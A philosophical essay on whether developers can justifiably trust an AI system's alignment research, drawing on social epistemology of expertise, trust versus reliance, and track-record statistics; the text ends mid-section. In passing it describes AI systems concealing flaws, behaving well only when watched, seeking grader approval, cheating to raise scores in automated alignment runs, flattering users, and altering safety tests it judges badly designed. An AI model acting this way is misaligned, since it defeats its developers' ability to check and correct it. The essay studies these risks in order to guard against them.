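# Trusting expertise one cannot verify: social epistemology applied to AI researchers

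## Why we depend on experts we cannot check

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through other people. One of its standing problems is that patients, jurors, voters and investors have to act on the word of specialists whose reasoning they cannot check, and some of those specialists are mistaken or dishonest. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers have since listed the signs of expertise that an outsider can observe, and economists have studied how much a listener can learn from an adviser with something to gain. Their work now also applies to AI systems, which have begun to do research, including research into whether AI systems are safe.

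Suppose a company asks one of its AI systems to work out how to train the system's successor safely. After some weeks the system delivers a training method and a long report, which concludes that a model trained this way will not deceive its users or resist correction. The conclusion rests on thousands of experiments that copies of the system designed and ran, and on a mathematical argument that the company's researchers can follow only in places. The researchers rerun a few of the experiments, find nothing wrong, and then have to decide whether to use the method.

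Work of this kind is alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. AI already does part of it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a magazine article on plans to automate the field, reports that current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, hopes for a model that is as good at this research as people are and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that a person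 gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the work; no part of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. The figure covers all AI research and development. Safety work is a small part of that, and used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

Anthropic's 26% figure illustrates the problem. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. An outsider who wants to know how much research Claude does therefore has to trust Anthropic, which itself relied on Claude's assessment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of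 AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced these measures, Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such numbers from inside the company.

### Believing without the evidence

The classic account of this dependence is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts with things he believes but has no evidence for, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for one of these beliefs, but life is too short to collect it for all of them.

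Suppose A is an expert who has evidence for some claim, and B is a layman who has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig holds that this gives B a good reason to believe it too, though an odd one, because it doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. B's reasons support only the view that A has carried out the inquiry the question requires. If B checks up on A by asking another expert, C, the chain gets longer, but it must still end with someone who has the evidence.

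B may lack the training to conduct the inquiry, or the talent to acquire that training, and may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and people would grow less rational the more their society knew, which he finds absurd. He concludes that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

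Experts also depend on other experts they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, after which five groups in different places analysed the results. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in their own paper was produced. On this picture, an expert is often a layman within their own field. The developers in the example therefore face the same problem, even though they are machine-learning researchers. Their case is also harder than the physicists', because each number in the physics paper presumably came from a colleague who had done the work and could answer for it. In the example, the chain ends with the AI system, so the developers must rely entirely on their reasons for thinking that the system did the inquiry properly and reported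 it honestly.

Hardwig accepts that a layman can have some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. These charges matter less among the expert's peers because they can test the argument itself and will discover any bias, which a layman cannot do.

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust "at least partially blind", and then dropped the qualifier, as Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001). Goldman dislikes the word "blind" because it suggests that a layperson cannot have any rational justification for trusting an expert. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or even that they are better than a rival's. Hardwig's 1985 formula allows for this, but he doubted that a layperson could get far. He thought a few well-chosen questions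 would expose the obvious quacks, and that beyond that a layperson could only ask other experts. He and Goldman disagree about how much an outsider can find out, and that has to be judged separately for each sign of expertise.

### Accepting by default, or only with evidence

Philosophers of testimony, meaning belief that rests on what others say, disagree about what a hearer needs before accepting a statement. Tyler Burge holds that a hearer who understands what someone presents as true may believe it unless there are stronger reasons not to. The hearer need not know anything about the speaker, and Burge does not think the principle is justified by experience. Richard Foley holds a similar view. People are drawn to such positions because the alternative seems hopeless. Nobody has personally checked enough of what others have told them to establish that people are generally reliable.

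Reductionists take the opposing view that all of testimony's authority comes from perception, memory and inference, and that a hearer therefore needs positive evidence about the speaker. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, argues that hearers can and should obtain independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy.

Goldman does not try to settle this, though he suggests that the evidence may be less scarce than Burge and Foley suppose, since a small child can see that the adult talking about the cat is looking at the cat. His main point is that on either view, the hearer's evidence about the speaker can determine whether the hearer is justified in believing them. For example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that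 the speaker is blindfolded and facing the other way.

The default does not help when two experts contradict each other, because it permits the hearer to believe each of them, and the hearer cannot believe both. To choose between them, the hearer has to learn something about the two speakers or about what other people think. Hardwig reached the same point and went little further. He wrote that unless the layman can somehow rank the experts, the choice is between suspending belief and settling it on some nonrational basis. The developers could easily face such a disagreement, since a second AI system or one sceptical colleague need only report that the new method leaves the danger in place.

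### Novices, putative experts and what a novice can see

Goldman defines a novice as someone who must judge a question, or the experts on it, without the knowledge to assess the question directly. Unlike scientists evaluating each other, a novice has no opinions of their own about the subject, or does not trust them enough to use them. Goldman also assumes that time, cost or ability will keep the novice from becoming an expert before they have to decide. The novice/expert problem is how such a person can justifiably decide which putative expert to believe.

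A putative expert is a person or system that is presented as an expert, by itself or by others, whether or not it is one. Goldman holds that a real expert has a substantial number of true beliefs about the field, far more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. *Experts*, a later survey by Grundmann, tests such definitions against awkward cases. In one, Max knows no advanced mathematics but can get an immediate answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always right, but he is not a mathematician. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan, by contrast, reached correct results without having proofs of them, and Grundmann counts him as an expert to whom lay mathematicians should clearly defer. An AI system that gives good answers might be like either man. If it mostly passes on what its training texts contain, it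 is like Max, except that it has no expert source to draw on for questions about the safety of a new kind of model.

A novice can check some of an expert's statements, called exoteric, but not others, called esoteric. A statement may be esoteric because the novice doesn't know the vocabulary, or because the novice understands the words but has no way to assess whether the statement is true. In the AI system's report, "the training run crashed twice" might be exoteric for a company director, who can ask the engineers on duty. "The method removes the tendency to deceive" is esoteric for nearly everybody. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time, as a forecast does when the predicted date arrives. But a safety claim may become checkable only after people have made the decision that depended on it.

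Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts:

- Arguments: the novice can listen to what each expert offers in support of one view and against the other, and to how each copes with objections.
- Agreement: the novice can find out how many other putative experts take each side.
- Appraisals by other experts: the novice can ask third parties how competent each expert is, and degrees and professional licences count as standing answers to that question.
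- Interests and biases: the novice can look for anything that might distort what an expert believes or says on the matter.
- Track record: the novice can look at how often each expert was right in the past.

Goldman does not claim the list is complete, and he thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Elizabeth Anderson thinks ordinary people can apply such tests, but Neil Levy doubts it.

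### When the expert may want something else

Interests are one of five items on Goldman's list. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks writers on expertise may understate their importance. He also complains that the theory of testimony developed around an unusual case, a stranger giving directions, who has no special knowledge and no reason to mislead. Much of the testimony that matters comes from people who know far more than the listener and want something, such as a scientist who wants a grant or a doctor who would like the patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck.

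Guerrero calls such a situation a strategic expertise context and gives it four conditions:

1. One party knows much less than the other, and both know this.
2. The gap exists because one of them is an expert and the other is not.
3. Their interests do not fully align.
4. The misalignment gives the non-expert at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

The conditions require only a serious possibility that the expert is deceiving someone. Guerrero argues that in these contexts a hearer is not entitled to accept testimony by default. Even a true belief formed this way may not be knowledge, because the hearer could easily have been told something false without noticing. He compares it to relying on one's eyes in a house of mirrors. He also suggests that strategic contexts may be common enough to discredit the default view in general, but this argument is weaker because, as he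 admits, nobody has data on how common they are. The narrower claim does not need such data, because someone who knows that an adviser may have other aims has the kind of special reason for doubt that Burge's default allows for.

The developers and their AI system easily meet the first two conditions. Conditions three and four are unusual in their case, because alignment researchers are still trying to find out whether an AI system's aims match its developers'. The developers want the system to help them answer that question about its successor, but the question is also open for the system itself. Its training is another reason for doubt. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that training by reward discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, since doing so would lower their reward. That is enough to satisfy condition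 four even if the system has no hidden plan. This holds whether or not it makes sense to speak of trusting such a system, in the sense of expecting goodwill from it, rather than merely relying on it.

Guerrero insists on separating several questions about an expert. Three of them matter throughout the study of AI advisers, namely whether the adviser is competent, whether it is sincere, and whether it is unbiased on the matter at hand. An AI system reporting on its own experiments may have misread them (a failure of competence) or found a flaw and left it out (a failure of sincerity). It may also be competent and sincere in general but have judged this evidence too favourably because its training rewarded conclusions that graders like. All three failures can produce the same report, but they call for different checks, and reducing one can make another worse. A more capable system will make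 fewer honest mistakes, but any deliberate omission will be harder to find. The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and of no consensus on what would be good enough.

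## Trusting an AI researcher and merely relying on it

The developers could use the new training method without trusting the AI system that produced it, just as they use a thermometer without trusting it. Philosophers call this reliance, which means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, without assuming anything about its attitude to you. Trust is reliance plus something more. Someone who only relied on you will be disappointed if you fail them, while someone who trusted you may feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust, though it notes some dissent.

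If trust requires something beyond reliance that only people can provide, then Hardwig's chain of experts now sometimes ends in an AI that nobody can trust in this sense. How much that matters depends on what trust requires, which philosophers disagree about.

### What trust adds

The modern debate began with Baier, who argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust someone is to depend on their good will. In one of her examples, Kant's habits are so regular that his neighbours use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. People can also depend on other things, such as each other's fear, and may continue to do so after trust has gone. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves can still count on the new security guards to scare poisoners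 off.

Baier's view leads to the goodwill condition, that one can trust only something that can be moved by concern for whoever trusts it. For Baier, the goodwill may be minimal, and trust can be reasonable if there are no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A thermometer still fails this condition, but an AI system trained to help its users might meet it if concern means only that the users' interests affect what the system does. If concern has to be felt, the developers can't establish that the system has it, because training rewards considerate text whether or not the system feels anything.

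Requiring goodwill may be too strict. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's point that a patient may trust a doctor for being professional, without expecting goodwill. He reports that most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill but kept her assumption that people can trust only agents. The developers are in much the same position as O'Neill's patient, since they would be content with a system that had no feelings about them and reported its results honestly.

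Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. On her account, to trust people is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of someone who has come to count on a colleague's food at lunch. The colleague has promised nothing, so this is mere reliance. But if the two enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's lunch in advance, that begins to look like a commitment, and the other person can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if the colleague then brings no food.

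An AI system can write that it will report every failed experiment, and may then do so, but it is harder to say whether it has committed itself. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* reports that Hawley's notion of commitment is broad and includes commitments that come with a role, so a system that works as a researcher might take on a researcher's commitments without promising anything. But people can hold someone to a commitment, and it is unclear what that would mean for an AI system. If it broke the commitment, it would apologise fluently but lose nothing by doing so. The developers' real remedy would be to retrain it, which is closer to repairing it than to holding it to its word.

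Karen Jones looks instead at how the trusted party responds. She holds that a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. The draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness* develops this account by comparing people with other things we depend on. We can control a river with embankments, but it cannot anticipate anyone. Dogs can anticipate what other dogs will do and adjust to it. People can also recognise that someone else's plans rest on an assumption about what they will do, and respond to that dependence, though they don't always do so. Share traders try to guess what other traders will do, and know that the others are guessing too, but they don't expect anyone to take their dependence into account. The draft proposes that we need a concept of trust, over and above reliance, for the cases where people do expect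 this.

An AI researcher comes closer to meeting this account than Baier's or Hawley's, because this account can be read as a demand on behaviour. The system would need to be competent, to represent what the developers are assuming, and to let their dependence affect what it does. To test for this, the developers could tell the system in some trials that another team will repeat all its experiments, and in others that the company will use its method without further checks, and then compare how careful it is. But a system with other aims would have its best opportunity when nobody was going to check its work, and if it suspected a test, it would be careful in every trial. Baier saw the same difficulty with people, and called trust an invitation to confidence tricksters.

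Russell Hardin thinks that a person is trustworthy in some matter when it is in their own interest to act in yours, which he calls encapsulated interest. On his account, trusting them just means believing this, and the trust is rational only if it rests on evidence. The account requires neither concern nor commitment, and it may appeal to developers, who are used to shaping a system's behaviour through rewards. It is not clear that an AI system has interests, but if earning reward counts as one, that interest encapsulates the developers' interest only as far as the grader can tell good research from bad.

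*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) retells a case of Potter's that causes trouble for accounts of trust like Hardin's. A sexist employer treats his female staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, and acting in their interest serves his own, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan concludes that accounts of trust that ignore motives are really accounts of reliance.

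Nguyen describes a kind of trust that need not be directed at an agent. When he walks along a pavement he does not wonder whether it will hold him, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes he checks each step. He relies on the ground in both places but trusts it only on the pavement. To trust something in this sense is to have an unquestioning attitude toward it, which Nguyen analyses as a disposition to accept that it will do its job and a further disposition to deflect doubts about that. After another driver swerved across a road and hit him head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver's good will, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. He also thinks that objects can betray people. An earthquake or a failing memory feels like a betrayal because the ground or the memory had become part of how the person functions.

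People can trust an AI researcher in this way, but their trust is an attitude of their own and isn't evidence that the system deserves it. Nguyen's example of how climbers learn to trust a rope shows the danger. Beginners who cannot stop worrying take repeated short practice falls until they are bored. Developers who have rerun forty of the system's experiments and found nothing wrong will get bored too. The climber's boredom is fairly safe, because each practice fall tests the rope for the job it will later have to do. But the fortieth rerun may provide no evidence about whether the method will work on a more capable successor.

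Nguyen warns that people can be gullible in a new way, by building technology into their own thinking too readily. The technology may then change without their noticing. Google Search, for instance, draws on modules from thousands of outside researchers and institutions, and these keep changing. When a company regularly updates its AI system, its staff may likewise carry their confidence in the old version over to the new one.

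### The case against trusting AI

Ryan was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which held that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. On his account, if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to B's actions. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and expects B to act out of goodwill or a commitment to their relationship. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions, but thinks it fails the rest because it feels nothing, and so cannot be moved by people's trust, and is not a proper subject of blame, and so cannot break a commitment. People can still predict what AI will do from its past performance, but Ryan counts that as reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine.

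Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI makes it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. Some philosophers, such as Matthias, think that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that someone must be held responsible for the harm, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's software had made its own decision. This seems right, but it does not depend on whether AI can properly be trusted, because an employer can be responsible for the mistakes of an employee whom everyone rightly trusts.

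The argument from feelings applies to fewer systems than Ryan's conclusion suggests. He limits the paper to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and says that such systems act on criteria their designers put in. The system in the example is not narrow, and its aims were shaped by training rather than written down by its developers. It may still feel nothing, but one can't argue that it has no motives of its own on the grounds that its designers specified all its aims.

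In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) notes that many philosophers, following Hardwig, hold that scientific teams cannot manage with reliance alone. Researchers have to trust their colleagues not to fake data, cut corners or steal ideas. They also depend on their colleagues' value-decisions, the trade-offs between risks that come up throughout a project. Peer review reduces the need for trust, but then someone has to trust the reviewers. In the developers' case, somebody had to decide how many deceptive answers the tests could turn up before the method counted as a failure. If the AI system decided this, no researcher on the project made that judgement or can answer for it.

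Scientists have long used instruments they do not understand, and Koskinen thinks the usual picture can accommodate this. They trust the people who designed and built the instrument, who do understand it and can take responsibility for it. Many AI systems break this arrangement because they have what Paul Humphreys calls essential epistemic opacity. A process is opaque in this sense when people, given their limits, cannot know everything about it that bears on the result. Nobody, including the developers, can therefore take full, informed responsibility for such a system. Scientists then depend on it in a way they previously depended only on people. Koskinen calls it an epistemic quasi-agent because it fills the role of a colleague but cannot take responsibility as a colleague would.

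One answer, from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is that scientists are justified in relying on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence would include verification and validation, checks for robustness, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that scientists do proceed like this, but objects that the account leaves out responsibility. She also describes how odd the failures can be. To attack image classifiers, researchers designed a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of colours but made the classifiers label the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it.

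Another answer is that human minds are opaque too, and scientists cope with that. Perhaps a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for the whole. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept a claim because of what went on in someone's head. The person making the claim has to give a public justification that others can examine, which may be impossible if the AI system is opaque.

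This reply works better against image classifiers than against AI researchers. The system in the example offered code, data and a mathematical argument as public justification. To the extent that other people can check these, it hardly matters how opaque the process behind them was. Koskinen similarly agrees with Eamon Duede that opaque AI causes no special trouble if it only suggests hypotheses and scientists justify them by other means. Her problem returns where the checking stops, because beyond that point the developers have only the system's own claims to go on. They could reduce the problem by checking more, but it will grow again if AI systems produce research faster than people can read it.

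### Thinner trust, and trust in the makers

Some philosophers respond by defining trust more loosely. Philip Nickel holds that to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it, and his account allows for trust in machines. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller speak of quasi-trust in instruments, because users can have expectations about how an instrument ought to work. Ryan calls attitudes of this kind misplaced trust. Koskinen more usefully distinguishes what a scientist can feel towards an instrument from what would justify relying on it. A looser definition may settle whether the feeling counts as trust, but it does not justify the reliance. On Nickel's account, the developers would still have to say what entitles them to rely on the system.

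Philosophers similarly disagree about whether AI systems can testify. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which is a mental state. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current AI systems have no mental states, but acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. If they have none, an AI system's report is not testimony under those accounts, and theories about when to accept testimony may not apply to it. Some writers therefore revise the concepts. Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony", and Rico Hauswald has redefined epistemic authority so that an AI system can have it.

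Bell thinks such revisions do little to settle whether anyone should believe what an AI system tells them. He proposes modeling the system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists reason by analogy. This means identifying how the system resembles a human expert and how it differs, then applying a conclusion about experts to the system only if the relevant features match. The method suits the novice/expert problem well, because a system can have a good or bad record, or be biased, whether or not it intends to communicate. Sincerity is harder to carry over. A system with no intentions cannot, strictly speaking, lie, but its training may still have made it likely to produce convenient falsehoods, and a developer has just as much reason to watch for those as for lies.

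Ryan has no objection to trusting the people and companies behind an AI system. He says that eBay bidders rely on the website and its algorithms, but trust the company and its staff to run the auction fairly. Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that Hawley thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. If so, the bidders may only be relying on eBay too. Nguyen raises a different difficulty. A climber who is wondering about an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, and the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant. He adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their systems work inside.

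A hospital or a regulator could still trust the developers. The developers cannot do the same, because they would be trusting themselves on a question whose answer they do not know. They can take responsibility for their own part by saying which experiments they repeated, which steps of the argument nobody followed, and why they went ahead. An outsider can trust them to be honest about this, and institutions can punish them if they are not. The outsider then has good grounds to believe their account of the checks, but this alone does not give good grounds to believe that the method is safe.

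A further reply is that a system whose training has given it values and aims no longer belongs with ropes and thermometers. Nguyen mentions in passing that people might be able to trust a complex artefact in the agent-directed sense if they can attribute some form of agency to it. But something can have aims without being open to blame, as one of Ryan's own examples shows. His list of things that can disappoint but cannot betray includes a computer, a lift and a dog that tears up a couch, and the dog, unlike the lift, has aims. An AI researcher may likewise pursue aims that conflict with its developers' without being something anyone can blame. It can also work out what its developers expect of it, which makes it much harder to manage than a dog.

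### Whether the distinction matters in practice

The developers want to know how likely it is that the method is safe, but in research they often cannot work this out from the system's past behaviour. A sceptic who says that the distinction between trust and reliance should not concern them assumes that they can. The sceptic might argue that calling their attitude trust or reliance does not change the probability, and would be right to add that feeling betrayed after a disaster would not help them.

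Kant's neighbours did not need to know why he went out when he did, because they wanted him to do the same thing every day. But people hire a researcher to handle questions that nobody has answered yet. Baier describes this kind of trust as entrusting, in which one person leaves something they value in another's care and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. The AI researcher decides which experiments to run, which odd results to follow up, when to stop, and what to put in the summary. Its earlier choices are only a rough guide to what it will do on a new question, so a lot depends on what it is trying to achieve.

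Trust also depends on whether the system understands the limits of what the developers have left to it. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if the babysitter means well, this is untrustworthy behavior. An AI researcher would make the same mistake if it was asked to evaluate a training method and altered the company's safety tests because it judged them badly designed, even if it was right about the tests.

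Potter's employer shows why motives matter even to people who only want to predict behaviour. As long as the courts enforce the law, he may act just like a decent employer. Staff who know his motive can predict how he will treat them if the law changes, which his conduct so far does not reveal. Similarly, an AI system that aims to find out whether a method works and one that aims to produce reports its graders will approve will behave alike wherever the graders can tell a good report from a bad one. They may behave differently on questions the graders cannot check, which are the ones where developers most need help. The approval-seeking system would not be betraying anyone, but its developers would be wrong to rely on it. Finding out what AI systems actually aim at requires experiments rather than a definition of trust.

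Good aims are not enough either. Ryan imagines a friend who sincerely promises to climb Mount Everest with him but is nowhere near fit enough. Ryan may believe that the friend means to keep the promise, but it would still be a mistake to count on him. Likewise, if an adviser is kind and honest but cannot do the work, that kindness is no reason to believe the adviser's conclusion.

Kindness can make advice worse, as when a doctor softens a bad prognosis to spare the patient. Bell notes that the sycophancy of language models, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, raises doubts about relying on their output. Users can easily mistake this tendency for goodwill. The developers therefore need the system to try to get the answer right and to say when it has failed, which goodwill alone does not ensure. Even then, they would have no reason to believe its conclusion without some evidence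 that it can do this kind of research.

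## What a track record shows

The most direct evidence that an adviser can do a certain kind of work is that it has done such work before. Goldman rates this evidence highly but sees a puzzle in it. To score an expert's past answers, a novice has to know which were right, so the novice could score only the exoteric ones, which anyone can check without training. But it is hard to see why getting those right should be a sign of expertise.

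Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only from a particular position. For example, when he wrote, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city's streets that day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly gets such statements right before others can check them, a novice can conclude that this person has some special way of knowing, without having to learn what it is.

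Mechanics and doctors build track records that people without their expertise can check. A car owner cannot assess a mechanic's claim that a repair will fix the fault, but can see afterwards whether the car runs. Luck is a plausible explanation for a correct answer when there are only two possibilities, but a poor one when there are thousands. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands and the scientists who first landed a spacecraft on the moon probably did not guess.

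### An answer that was hard to find and quick to check

AI now has a success of this kind in mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Keller posed in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as a very casual social media post. The conjecture is about functions that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, points close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture says that in this case no two points do, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial function reverses the first.

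Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the function in full. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can put numbers into a formula can check those three points in a few minutes, and the determinant takes a brief calculation. Finding the function was much harder. By Tao's count, its coefficients had to satisfy 1,299 equations, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients, so he thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

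*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) soon confirmed the result with a computer proof checker. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, recalls in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that a former student emailed him the example within hours. He knew that AI was involved but had no idea how the function had been found. He later derived essentially the same function with elementary mathematics by making the simplest choice at each step, although Alpöge's example had suggested where to start.

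None of these mathematicians had to trust Claude, because they could check its work themselves. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. Similarly, if an AI system found one conversation in which a newly trained model lied, the developers could easily check it. But the claim that a training method removes deception covers every situation the trained model might encounter, so one example can't establish it. Successes like the Jacobian counterexample are better evidence that an AI system can find flaws than that it can rule them out.

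### Success and integrity

Guerrero distinguishes an expert's record of success from the expert's record of epistemic integrity. The record of success consists of results that outsiders can observe, as when ten friends have used the same mechanic for years and the fault never came back. The record of integrity concerns how honestly and responsibly the expert has behaved. Guerrero suggests looking for evidence that the expert has:

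- plagiarised or faked data;
- misled people, for instance by cherry-picking data or quoting out of context;
- misrepresented the views of opponents;
- avoided peer review, or refused to let other experts assess the work;
- withheld data, methods, or results that conflict with the expert's own views;
- repeated claims after others publicly refuted them, without answering the refutation;
- claimed expertise in fields beyond their own;
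- offered opinions for hire, or lent their authority to people who lack integrity themselves.

He thinks a novice ideally needs records of both an expert's competence and their sincerity, since neither guarantees the other, but he doubts that novices can often get them. Public information about most experts is patchy and partly self-promotion, and some fields are too young to have a record or have no agreed definition of success.

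An AI system's integrity record could be much fuller than a person's, because its developers can store everything it writes while it works, but reading it all is harder than storing it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The AI systems also sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when this would happen. Even a spotless record doesn't prove integrity, because an adviser that behaves well in order to be believed later will also have one.

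### How much a clean record supports

Everything on Guerrero's list is misconduct, so an expert has a good integrity record if nobody has found any. Similarly, a safety record is often good because the disaster has not happened yet.

If a system fails each task independently with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit this formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They give it for *n* above 30.

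After 300 successes and no failures, the developers can put the failure rate below 1%. They would need about three million successes without a failure to put it below one in a million. A system that fails once in a thousand tasks would still complete 300 of them without a failure 74% of the time, so a clean record barely distinguishes it from a system that fails once in a million. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable if a failure only wastes an experiment, but it is far too high if a failure means releasing a dangerous model.

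The upper bound is a limit on how high the risk could plausibly be, not an estimate of it. The bound is 10% for an operation that surgeons have performed 30 times without a death and 1% for one they have performed 300 times, but that alone is no reason to think the first is ten times as dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known about the risk. It also warns against starting from supposedly neutral assumptions, because these can conflict. If we assume at the outset that every failure rate is equally likely, the expected rate after 300 successes is about 1 in 300, but the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives about half that. Surgeons can draw on experience with similar operations, but developers have less to draw on if their new model can do things that no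 earlier model could.

### When past successes stop being a guide

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the same system will keep doing the same kind of task, that its failures are independent, and that nobody has left cases out of the record. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

Surgeons change slowly, but a company may replace its AI model within months, and the new version has no record of its own. Goldman suggests that when proven experts train other people, the trainees probably have comparable expertise. A new model is a little like a trainee if its developers built it with methods and data similar to those used for the old one, but the training that makes it more capable may also change its aims. However, developers can test a fixed version of a model on thousands of short tasks before relying on it, which no hospital can do with a surgeon, though they cannot do the same with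 research projects that take months.

Running many copies also adds less evidence than it seems to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that AI research agents share weights, training processes and data, so the uncertainties in their results are correlated. If 300 runs fall into 30 groups of ten, and the runs in each group always succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%, not 1%.

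The questions change too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and that many of these are hard to supervise. An AI system's work on them may look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if the system isn't attempting sabotage. A good record on tasks with clear answers does not show how often this happens, and questions whose answers can never be checked cannot add to the record.

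*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, a forum post, proposes withholding everything after 2020 from a system's training data, then testing whether it can forecast later events and discover the key results of the following years. This reverses the eclipse case, because the developers already know the answers and the system does not. According to the post, the system would still have to carry its good habits over from work that is easy to grade to work that is not, which an approval-seeking system might fail to do. A commenter added that developers would have to restrict the system's knowledge severely to stop it from telling original research apart from work that people know how to evaluate. Such restrictions might make it useless for many kinds of research, but without them its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

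Selection can distort a record in either direction. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a top scientist who attempts only extremely hard questions may have a worse record than a mediocre one. Companies, by contrast, have an incentive to announce their AI systems' successes. If 1,024 systems each guess at ten yes-or-no questions, on average one will get all ten right, and anyone who sees only that system's record will take it for an expert.

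### When everyone follows the best record

Huang shows with a computer simulation that a community may fail to identify its best experts even when everyone can see a complete and accurate record for every expert on the same question.

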